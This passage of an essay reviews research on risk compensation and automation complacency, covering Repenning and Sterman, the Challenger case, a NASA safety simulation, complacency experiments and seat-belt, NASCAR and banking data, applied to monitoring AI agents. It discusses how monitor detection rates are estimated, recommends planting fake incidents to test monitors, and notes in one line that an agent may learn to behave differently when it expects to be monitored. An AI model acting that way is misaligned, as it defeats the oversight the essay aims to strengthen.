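In their example of how managers learn the wrong lesson from it, managers think staff are slacking and press them for the equivalent of six more hours of work a week. Staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by dropping improvement work. The managers don't see that improvement work has been dropped, so they credit all six hours to their toughness and overestimate its effect threefold. Staff also have reasons to hide the shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first.

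When prevention succeeds, managers have nothing to see. The paper's title is a remark by an engineer at a car company. Many of the firms in the study rewarded people who rescued failing projects over those who kept projects from failing. In a later working paper about one firm, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), Repenning and Sterman again put much of the blame on the delay between investing in improvement and seeing the reward.

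Some of the evidence comes from company records. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it was spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, while its plants were running 10 to 15 per cent less. Plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance then cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 per cent, while costs rose 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants without one. A similar programme at BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, raised maintenance costs by 30 per cent in the first six months, and a manager who judged it then would have cancelled it, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

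The plants that took up the programme may have differed from the others in ways that also affected costs. More importantly, in Repenning and Sterman's account the cuts start because of pressure for output, not trust in a safeguard. Their work helps explain why managers fail to notice that a cut was a mistake, but it isn't evidence that confidence in oversight caused the cut.

### Success and shrinking margins

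A clean record can also lead people to change the system that produced it. In *Challenger*, a study of the space shuttle lost in 1986, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue that repeated success and gradual acclimatisation change how likely decision-makers think future success is. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and as both try to learn from experience, they "fine-tune" the system by trimming safety margins that seem larger than necessary. Fine-tuning lowers the chance of success and continues until a serious failure occurs.

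A hypothetical example shows how long this could last. Suppose an operator starts with a 0.1 per cent chance of failure per launch and, after every 20 successes, trims its safety margins enough to double that risk. It has a 54 per cent chance of completing 100 launches without a failure. If it does, it will have trimmed the margins five times, and the next launch will have a 3.2 per cent chance of failure, 32 times that of the first. The operator's perfect record will have come entirely from launches with wider safety margins than the next one.

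Starbuck and Milliken interpret a single disaster, so their study can't establish how often organisations trim safety margins in this way. It identifies a form of link (c) in which each step looks like learning. Each success at the current margin seems to justify a slightly smaller margin, so a large risk can build up without anyone deciding to take it.

### A simulation of NASA's safety effort

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) includes several of these loops in a computer model of NASA's shuttle programme. System dynamics is a method of simulating how quantities change when they affect one another, often after a delay.

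Dulac and colleagues began with a simple version of their model, drawn after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Pressure to perform raises the launch rate, and each success raises expectations, which adds to the pressure. Budget cuts, lower priority and complacency all reduce safety work, and complacency grows as engineers fix problems. Accidents usually take years to follow, so managers become falsely confident that the cuts have done no harm and push for more. In the simulation, risk rises slowly and unnoticed, then oscillates. The researchers concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the programme seems most successful.

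The full model has nine parts, which they built and tested separately before connecting them.

| Part of the model | Main variables |
|---|---|
| Perceived success | Successful launches so far, recent safety record, serious incidents and accidents |
| Launch rate | Management's expectations, schedule pressure, backlog, delays |
| Safety resources | Money and staff for safety, its priority relative to launching, budget pressure |
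| Safety knowledge and staffing | Number, skill and experience of NASA's and contractors' safety staff, hiring, departures, share of work contracted out |
| Safety efforts | Adequacy of resources, processes and standards, NASA's ability to oversee contractors |
| Incident learning | Share of problems that staff report and investigate, fear of reporting, share of fixes that address only symptoms, waivers of safety requirements |
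| Ageing and maintenance | Age of the shuttles, maintenance, upgrades, original design lifetime |
| Independent Technical Authority | Credibility, power, workload, quality of safety analyses, ability to attract respected engineers |
| Risk | Incidents and accidents, vehicle age, inspections, hazard analysis, response to anomalies |

NASA introduced the Independent Technical Authority to improve safety decisions. Dulac and colleagues ran the model 200 times, varying the settings that describe the authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, but its effectiveness slowly declined after the early success as safety came to look like a solved problem and resources moved to more urgent work. In the remaining runs, the authority collapsed and accidents became frequent. Safety funding returned after the accidents,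 but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use it well, and overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying. A shock that ends false confidence may therefore come too late to restore oversight.

Almost all of this is assumption. The modellers drew on interviews with current and former NASA employees, accident reports, books and Leveson's long association with the agency. They checked that each part of the model behaved sensibly by itself, for example that safety resources stayed constant without schedule or budget pressure. They report no comparison between the model's output and NASA's records. Since they wrote complacency into the equations, its appearance in the results is not evidence that it occurred at NASA.

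The simulation is more useful for working out which warning signs would appear early if the loops are real. Waivers accumulate noticeably only once risk is rising fast. The number of problems under investigation rises sooner, but Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may not hear about every problem. That count therefore has the same weakness as the company's empty log. The modellers suggest that the health of the authority may be the best early indicator. Nobody can measure it directly, but NASA could watch whether the authority keeps recruiting the best people.

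### When a clean record is good evidence

A long record of success is still some evidence of safety, and an organisation that never learns from it wastes money. Suppose a company knows that its monitor catches 90 per cent of incidents and wants to know whether 1 or 5 per cent of runs contain one. The chance of 100 runs without an alert would be 40.5 per cent at the lower rate, but only 1 per cent at the higher rate. In this case, the absence of alerts favours the lower rate by about 40 to 1.

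The rule of three can also make people too cautious, because it gives an upper limit rather than a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire when later decisions rely on them. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 1 in 100, but an analyst who started out treating every possible rate of detections as equally likely would put the chance of a detection on the next run at 1 in 302. Another standard way of representing ignorance gives 1 in 602. The paper recommends combining the record with everything else known about the system, partly because such methods disagree.

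The share of incidents a monitor catches can determine whether more checking is worth paying for. Suppose the monitor has flagged no incidents in 3,000 runs, a missed incident costs $20,000, and a thorough human review costs $50 a run. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the rate of detected incidents. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of incidents and one that catches 10 per cent could both produce this record. At 90 per cent, the monitor misses at most about one incident in 9,000 runs, so a perfect reviewer would save no more than about $2 a run and the company should stop the reviews. At 10 per cent, it could miss incidents in as many as 0.9 per cent of runs, and the reviewer could save up to $180 a run.

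The inference is therefore sound only if the company knows the detection rate from some other source. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations with little experience of an event can study their few cases in much more detail or simulate the experience they lack. They also need to interpret the result correctly, not just agree on it, because a management team can agree completely that silence means safety and be wrong. Near misses provide extra cases, but people can read them as proof of success or as signs of vulnerability, as Georgetown University notes in an account of research on airlines.

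For a monitored AI agent, simulation can mean planting fake incidents and counting how many the monitor catches. Catching three out of three favours World A over World B by 729 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than 100 silent runs could give in either direction. But the planted incidents have to be about as hard to catch as real ones, or the test will itself create false confidence.

The system must also not have changed, as it did at the chemical plant when management cut the patrols and raised the pressure after six quiet months. Staff must still be willing to report what they see, and the agent must not have learned to behave differently when it expects the monitor to notice.

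Even then, a clean record gives little information about very rare events or kinds of failure that have never occurred. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can estimate the probability of unseen outcomes to within a given percentage without further assumptions about how outcomes are distributed. The rule of three still holds, but it only provides an upper limit and can't distinguish between possibilities far below it. With perfect detection, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 74 per cent if a disaster struck once in 1,000 runs on average, and almost 100 per cent if it struck once in a million. The company's expected losses would differ a thousandfold between the two cases, but its records would probably look the same.

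## Laboratory experiments on checking and risk

In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the failures themselves, so they can count the ones that go undetected, while a company with no incidents on record may not know how many its monitor missed. Most of these experiments test link (b), from confidence to less checking. A smaller group, mainly on near misses and protective equipment, tests link (c), from confidence to more risk.

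### Watching a reliable machine

In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, but for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the variable system caught roughly four-fifths.

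When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently no matter how the system behaved, so steady performance alone didn't make them complacent. The result supports link (b), if attention counts as investment in supervision. It doesn't show that people gave the gauges too little attention overall, since Parasuraman and colleagues did not work out how much attention was appropriate when steering and fuel also mattered.

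In an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had eighty students fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. When the aid did not flag an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students with only the instruments responded to 97 per cent of the same events. Many students also followed the aid's instruction when it was wrong and the instruments contradicted it. This is evidence for link (d) as well as (b), because people did worse on those events than they would have done without the safeguard.

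*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both novices and experts show complacency and that simple practice does not remove it.

Seeing an automated aid fail may do more than practice to make people check it. Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in 2008 in two experiments, each with 24 participants who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid. In the first, the aid diagnosed faults, and the researchers measured how much of the relevant data participants looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training looked up more, though still not everything they needed.

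The second experiment, reported by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a different failure. Some participants trained with an alarm that sometimes failed to sound, while a comparison group was only told that failures might occur. People who had experienced these failures watched more closely for faults and overlooked fewer of them, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. They seem to have learned only about the particular failure they had seen. If this carries over to AI, staff who have seen a monitor miss an attack might start looking for missed attacks but still accept its explanation of every alert it raises.

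### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Participants in those studies had to learn from experience how reliable the machine was, but in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* Dell'Acqua told his participants. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates with good mathematical ability. The candidates had taken part in an international survey that tested their maths, so he could score every decision. One group had no AI. The others had recommendations from an AI described as right in about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or more than 99 per cent of cases. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

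The two imperfect algorithms predicted maths scores from survey data and are far less capable than current AI, but the experiment is still useful for understanding how people respond to a stated level of accuracy. The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

| Stated accuracy of the AI | Seconds per application | Decisions that followed the AI | Correct decisions |
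|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | – | 72% |
| About 75% | 30 | 53% | 75% |
| About 85% | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| More than 99% | 19 | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. These times suggest a slightly different conclusion from Dell'Acqua's, which is that good AI makes people fall asleep at the wheel. Confidence in the better tool did not cut effort below its normal level, but the weaker tool seems to have prompted extra work, perhaps because recruiters had to decide when to believe it. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application, another measure of effort, hardly differed between the groups.

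The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is also thin. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.5). On a second measure, a 1-to-10 scale that also took account of how sure recruiters were, the group with the weaker AI did better by 0.2 points, at the edge of statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the descriptions of the two tools differed in wording as well as in the percentage. The better tool was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some", so it is unclear which difference the recruiters responded to.

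Collins's main objection is that the 85 per cent accurate AI would have done better by itself, since the recruiters' changes lowered accuracy to 74 per cent. Even recruiters whose AI was almost perfect overruled it about 15 per cent of the time, and nearly all of those changes were mistakes, so in this task the harm came from relying on the AI too little.

In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer can make the effort to find the right answer for certain, or accept the AI's suggestion without effort. Decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because the reviewer always makes the effort, and also if the AI is perfect, because no effort is needed. Between these extremes, improving the AI can make decisions worse because the reviewer may stop trying. A reviewer who underrates the AI therefore makes better decisions. But the theory applies only if effort improves decisions, and the recruiters were right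 only 72 per cent of the time without help. A company would need to know how accurate its reviewers are without AI before it worried about their attention.

The 72 per cent of recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience spent 11 extra seconds per application with the weaker AI, and the others spent 9. The near-perfect AI raised the experienced recruiters' accuracy by 11 points and the others' by 17, because the experienced recruiters followed its advice less often.

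### Reviewing language models

Experiments from 2025 used language models, or imitations of them, as the adviser. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people screened résumés of matched quality for 16 occupations. In some cases they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of one race, to a degree based on estimates of bias in real systems. People chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one, but chose candidates from the favoured group up to 90 per cent of the time when the AI was biased.

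Some people's choices shifted even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. This suggests that people can defer to a system they don't much trust, which counts against a simple account in which confidence causes them to stop checking. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that people may follow a machine because they are reluctant to do the analysis needed to disagree with it. If so, telling reviewers the true error rate would not be enough to make them check.

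Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the rest.

The trial shows that a language model's errors can mislead trained professionals who are free to ignore them. It can't show that confidence in the model was the reason, since every doctor was given the same description of it and no group worked without advice. Bad advice might have misled even a doctor who was checking as carefully as possible. To test link (b), an experiment would need to show everyone the same output, tell each group something different about its reliability, and record what people looked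 up. Such experiments would be especially useful for AI agents, because a reviewer who approves an agent's actions all day sees long runs of harmless requests. User data shows this habit of approving actions more directly.

### When somebody else is also watching

A reviewer may also put less effort into a check shared with a colleague than into one done alone. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, and researchers in Berlin have run a series of experiments to look for it in safety checks.

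In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Participants ordered supplies, changed coolant and checked an automated controller, which the researchers described as reliable but imperfect. A full check required opening two readings. People who thought they were the only ones watching the controller fully checked 112 of its 144 decisions on average, compared with 85 for people who believed a partner was checking the same decisions. The second group also checked less as the session went on, while the first group checked slightly more.

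Each pair together covered 125 decisions. Cymek and colleagues note that this was not significantly more than the 112 covered by a solo worker, and conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. That conclusion may be too strong. If both partners had checked independently and as often as a solo worker, together they would have covered about 137 decisions, so loafing removed around half of the expected gain. With 36 people, the experiment could easily have failed to detect the remaining half.

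The controller never failed in that experiment, so there were no failures to miss. It did fail in two later experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. People who had partners but expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as those working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an earlier experiment with the same pattern, except that expecting individual feedback reduced the loafing without eliminating it.

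The feedback result is relevant to link (a). Both groups had a partner and the same reason to trust that partner, so they should have been similarly confident in the overall arrangement. They differed in whether anyone would notice their own effort. Much of the loss therefore looks like diffusion of responsibility, which a more accurate estimate of the partner's reliability might not fix.

Confidence seems to matter more when one person checks after another. In an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), two people inspected chemical products in turn. People who inspected second saw that the first inspector made almost no errors. They checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

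Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurred, and moving the mouse brought a small square into focus, so the researchers could record where people looked. Half the students received boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. It marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the task, then missed five. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, compared with 3.3 for students who followed the robot.

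The groups did not differ on anything else the researchers measured. Both uncovered about 90 per cent of each image, took about the same time, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suspect that students with the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. They cite two precedents. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that some people missed an error even after opening the data that would have revealed it. In a study by Sarter and colleagues (2007), most of the pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

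The Berlin experiments differ in which signs of effort changed.

| Experiment | Partner | What fell | What did not clearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues | Person | Full checks, from 112 to 85 | Self-rated motivation |
| *Redundant Automation Monitoring* | Person, team score only | Checks, and failures found | – |
| *Social Loafing with Robots* | Person or robot | Self-rated effort, lowest with the robot | Speed and errors in filling gift bags |
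| *Lean back or lean in?* | Robot | Missed defects found, from 4.2 to 3.3 of 5 | Area searched, time, self-rated effort |

The last row matters for any company that judges its reviewers by time spent per item or number of files opened, because both figures could stay the same while the reviewers catch less.

But the finding is fragile. It rests on five defects per student, and the reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold for significance. The red marks might also have drawn students' eyes away from unmarked defects without reducing their motivation.

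Working with the robot was also much better overall. Students who worked alone found about 80 per cent of the 96 defects and missed around 19. The robot caught 91, and if the students left its marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, fewer than two defects per student went undetected. The students who relied on the robot may have been less attentive, but a factory manager who compared only these two arrangements would be right to use the robot. Whether the manager could ship the boards to a customer who had asked for no defects depends on how much the remaining defects matter.

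A second watcher doesn't seem to help professional crews much either. According to Cymek and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues (2001) found that aircrews were not obviously better than individuals at avoiding errors with automated systems.

### Choices after a near miss

The experiments so far have been about effort. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied what people do with risk itself after a lucky escape.

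Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, first asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager whose mission narrowly escaped failure by luck much like the one who succeeded, and both well above the one who failed. An organisation that judges managers this way gives them little reason to investigate a near miss.

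In a second set of studies, information about near misses led people to choose a riskier option. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described one of these studies in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Participants in a simulated Mars rover mission had to decide whether to drive on or wait when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. The storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

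Participants in both groups put the risk of a storm wrecking the wheels at 40 per cent, so the drivers were more comfortable with the danger rather than convinced that it was smaller. Surviving several storms could have justified a lower estimate, because it is evidence of a sturdy rover. If an engineer thought it equally likely that a storm wrecks the wheels 40 per cent of the time or 5 per cent of the time, three safe storms would favour the lower figure by about four to one. Dillon and Tinsley therefore separate the risk people feel from the probability they calculate, and argue that near misses lower the felt risk without necessarily lowering the calculated probability.

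This is the clearest laboratory evidence for link (c), though it complicates link (a). A manager might state a detection rate accurately and still take more risk after a run of lucky escapes, so a survey of stated detection rates alone would not reveal the problem. The confidence in these experiments also came from luck, since nobody told participants that the rover had a new safeguard.

Risk experts responded in much the same way to familiar hazards. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* summarises a 2011 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague asked professional risk experts and members of the public to make choices about flood insurance and hurricane evacuation. Both groups chose less protection if they had escaped an earlier disaster by chance. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) quotes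 Dillon's explanation that people may acknowledge the role of chance but still come to treat a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect on risk-taking. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling, and for people with different amounts of real experience.

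Real evacuations are a harder test of the laboratory results, and at least one is not consistent with them. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina, and Fran followed in the same season. Dow and Cutter looked for but did not find a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who had prepared for Bertha in vain would ignore the next warning.

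### Penalties and bicycle helmets

The theory of the inspection game predicts that a heavier penalty will reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. Heiko Rauhut (2009) tested this with participants who could steal money from one another and pay to inspect. Heavier punishment reduced inspections, as predicted, but it also reduced theft.

So people spent less on supervision once another protection was in place, and this group was still better off. Inspectors seem to respond to incentives as link (b) requires, while thieves respond to the penalty itself without working out how inspectors will react to it. Rauhut and Marcel Junker (2009) reproduced much of this behaviour by simulating people who simply repeat what has worked before. If that is how people play, the fall in inspections is less dangerous than it would be in equilibrium, at least over the length of an experiment.

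Experiments on protective equipment test link (c) most directly, and their results are weak. Tim Gamble and Ian Walker (2016) asked 80 people to play a computer game in which they earned money by inflating a balloon and lost it if the balloon burst. Half wore a bicycle helmet and half a baseball cap, and the researchers told them the headgear was only there to hold an eye-tracker. Those in helmets took more risk. A helmet can't protect anyone from losing at a computer game, so if the effect is real, it came from a vague feeling of safety rather than a belief about protection.

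Barbara Schmidt and colleagues (2019) also tested people with or without a helmet, but used a different gambling game, so their study isn't an exact repeat. They did not find riskier play among helmet wearers, though they recorded less in them of a type of brain activity that they associate with cognitive control. One positive result and one failure to replicate are poor grounds for thinking that protection in general makes people reckless. Even in the face-mask study, where the protection was relevant to the risk, people compensated only in part.

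### From participants to organisations

None of these participants set a budget. When they checked less, they opened fewer readings or spent fewer seconds on a page, and they could do better on the next task. A company that dismisses half its reviewers makes a more lasting decision, but it decides more slowly, often with auditors or safety staff who can object. An experiment on attention can show that a remaining reviewer will probably catch less than the company assumes, but not that managers will cut the team. The NASA participants' ratings of managers are about as close as these studies come to an organisational decision.

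The stakes were also far too small to settle how people behave when lives depend on their work. The students in Berlin worked for course credit or about €15. Missing a defect had no consequences for them, so they may have loafed more than an inspector who could lose a job over it. However, participants in a laboratory know that someone is studying them, which probably makes them loaf less. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek said the laboratory setting was the main limitation of the robot study and called for tests with skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

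The largest difference may be how often failures occur. A recruiter using the AI that was 85 per cent accurate met a wrong recommendation about once in seven applications, and half the doctors in the Pakistan study could see wrong advice in every second case. If an AI agent did something dangerous once in 5,000 actions, a person who reviewed 200 actions a day would meet one such action about every five weeks. Experiments rarely last that long. The flight simulation produced complacency in 20 minutes, and students in the circuit-board experiment saw the robot mark 72 defects without a miss before it failed. Reviewers in a well-run company might go months without seeing a failure, so laboratory detection rates could easily overstate how many failures they would catch.

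## Field data from roads, banks, workplaces and airlines

Crash statistics, bank balance sheets and injury claims record years of decisions by people whose own lives or savings were at stake. Studies of these records differ mainly in the quality of their comparison groups, and most infer people's beliefs from their behaviour.

### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns. The economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many road deaths there would have been without the rules, and compared that with the actual number. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found no fall in total deaths. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did.

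Deaths outside the car matter here because a seat belt can't protect a pedestrian. If more pedestrians die after drivers get belts, one explanation is that the drivers have become less careful. Peltzman inferred this from death rates and had no measure of how safe drivers felt. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking", which is milder than his reputation suggests.

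Many other things changed in the same years. Motorcycling was growing quickly, for example, which would raise motorcyclists' deaths however car drivers behaved. The rules also combined features drivers notice every day with others, such as the steering column, that they would probably never think about, so we can't tell from the data whether drivers responded only to protection they noticed. That would have been the best evidence that belief was responsible.

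Economists argued over these data for decades. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed both the data and the method. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering benefits seemed to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, concluded that compensation was large enough to matter, although they couldn't estimate it precisely. A national series has only one observation a year, so it is not surprising that reasonable changes to the model gave different answers.

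Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out that most earlier tests found some compensation but used data aggregated over states or the whole country. They followed individual motorists instead and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this to mean that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. That is possible, but failing to find a benefit is weaker evidence for it than observing people drive faster.

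### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing offers a cleaner comparison. Russell Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he and Todd Nesbit could watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. NASCAR, which runs the main American stock-car series, also requires the safety equipment, so cautious drivers aren't the only ones who have it.

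Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as their cars got safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) quotes the effect as about 2 per cent more reckless driving for a 10 per cent improvement in safety. If this means that each crash is 10 per cent less likely to injure the driver and there are 2 per cent more crashes, injuries fall by about 8 per cent, so the extra crashes cancelled about a fifth of the benefit. In case the mix of drivers had changed, Sobel and Nesbit also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, and found that they too crashed more as their cars got safer.

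Later work found a similar or larger response. Andrew Maness studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013, and the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014) reports his estimate that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8 per cent for each 10 per cent gain in safety. By the same arithmetic, an increase of that size would cancel about a third of the safety gain. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which would mean that drivers' behavior offset the entire gain.

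Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' Is Racin'"*, found strong evidence that a major safety rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. Their data include the introduction of a restraint that protects a driver's head and neck but does not protect pit crews.

None of these studies asked drivers how safe they felt, but a driver who straps on a neck restraint before every race knows it is there and has good reason to think it works. The studies are therefore solid evidence for link (c), from confidence to more risk. They provide little evidence about mistaken confidence, since the drivers in the NASCAR data took more risk and still suffered fewer injuries.

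### Seat belts and helmets

Ordinary motorists seem to respond much less. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used records from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997, when almost every state adopted a seat-belt law, though at different times. They also had data on how many people wore belts, which most earlier researchers lacked.

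Cohen and Einav found that higher belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no clear effect on deaths outside them. They removed permanent differences between states and used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. In a simple comparison of states, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died where more people wore belts, which appears to support Peltzman. But more car occupants died there too, which suggests that another factor was involved. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives.

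The effect on deaths outside cars is unclear, but it could still be real. At the upper end of their 95 per cent confidence interval, a 10 per cent rise in belt use would increase these deaths by about 2 per cent, or about 100 a year on top of the country's roughly 5,000. Their central estimate for car occupants implies about 470 fewer deaths out of 35,000. Even on this pessimistic reading, the added deaths outside cars would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved.

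The test could miss risk that falls only on the people in the car, such as taking an empty country road too fast. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the federal estimate of 5,536. Compensation might explain part of the gap, or the federal figure might have been too high. They again found no significant effect of belt use when they looked at the number of accidents in 17 states, though police records of minor accidents are unreliable.

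Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Most of their estimates again showed no effect on deaths among people outside cars. But when they gave larger states more weight, three of four estimates showed more of these deaths after a state moved to this stricter enforcement, as risk compensation would predict. The evidence therefore rules out a large effect on other road users more convincingly than a small one.

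Studies of bicycle helmets outside the laboratory give similar results. In a 2019 review, Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies of whether helmet use is associated with riskier behaviour. Eighteen did not support the idea and only two clearly supported it. In several, people with helmets rode more carefully. That doesn't prove that helmets make people careful, because careful people may be more likely to buy them. This selection could also hide some tendency to take more risks when wearing a helmet.

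### Child-resistant caps

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring protective caps on aspirin and some other medicines. In a 1984 paper, the economist Kip Viscusi compared trends in child poisonings before and after the rule. He found no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, while the trend in children swallowing painkillers shifted upwards. He blamed a general fall in parents' caution that extended to products without the new caps.

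If he was right, this is an unusually harmful kind of overconfidence, because protective caps on some bottles made parents careless with bottles that had none. But he inferred the carelessness from the poisonings. Parents might also have left the protective caps off because they were hard to open, which would weaken the protection without making anyone feel safer.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reached a much more favourable conclusion about deaths. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that the caps saved about 700 children from the early 1970s onwards, after accounting for the general decline in accidental child deaths and changes in how much medicine people consumed. The commission was judging a rule that it enforces, but both findings could be true. Deaths could fall while poisonings did not, because a child who needs longer to open a bottle may swallow fewer tablets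 before an adult arrives.

This is also one of the few cases in which someone asked people what they believed. The Maryland Poison Center cites a survey by the charity Safe Kids Worldwide in which one in three parents thought it was fine to leave medicine within a child's sight if the packaging was child-resistant. Such packaging is meant only to slow a child down. The survey is good evidence for link (a), a belief that protection is adequate, but it doesn't show that these parents would have put the medicine away if it had come in an ordinary bottle.

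### Insured banks

The best field evidence that protection reduces supervision comes from American banking. Between 1907 and 1917, eight states passed laws to insure bank deposits through funds that member banks paid into and the state did not guarantee. State-chartered banks could join these funds, but the Supreme Court kept nationally chartered banks out, so insured and uninsured banks did business in the same places at the same time.

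Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, assembled balance sheets for almost 11,000 banks from 1900 to 1920. They compared changes in insured banks with changes in national banks in the same states, and with changes in state and national banks in neighbouring states that had no insurance. Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that had no practical effect until the states acted again, so insurance began only in 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. Deposits in state banks jumped when the insurance started, so the political mood that produced the laws was probably not the cause.

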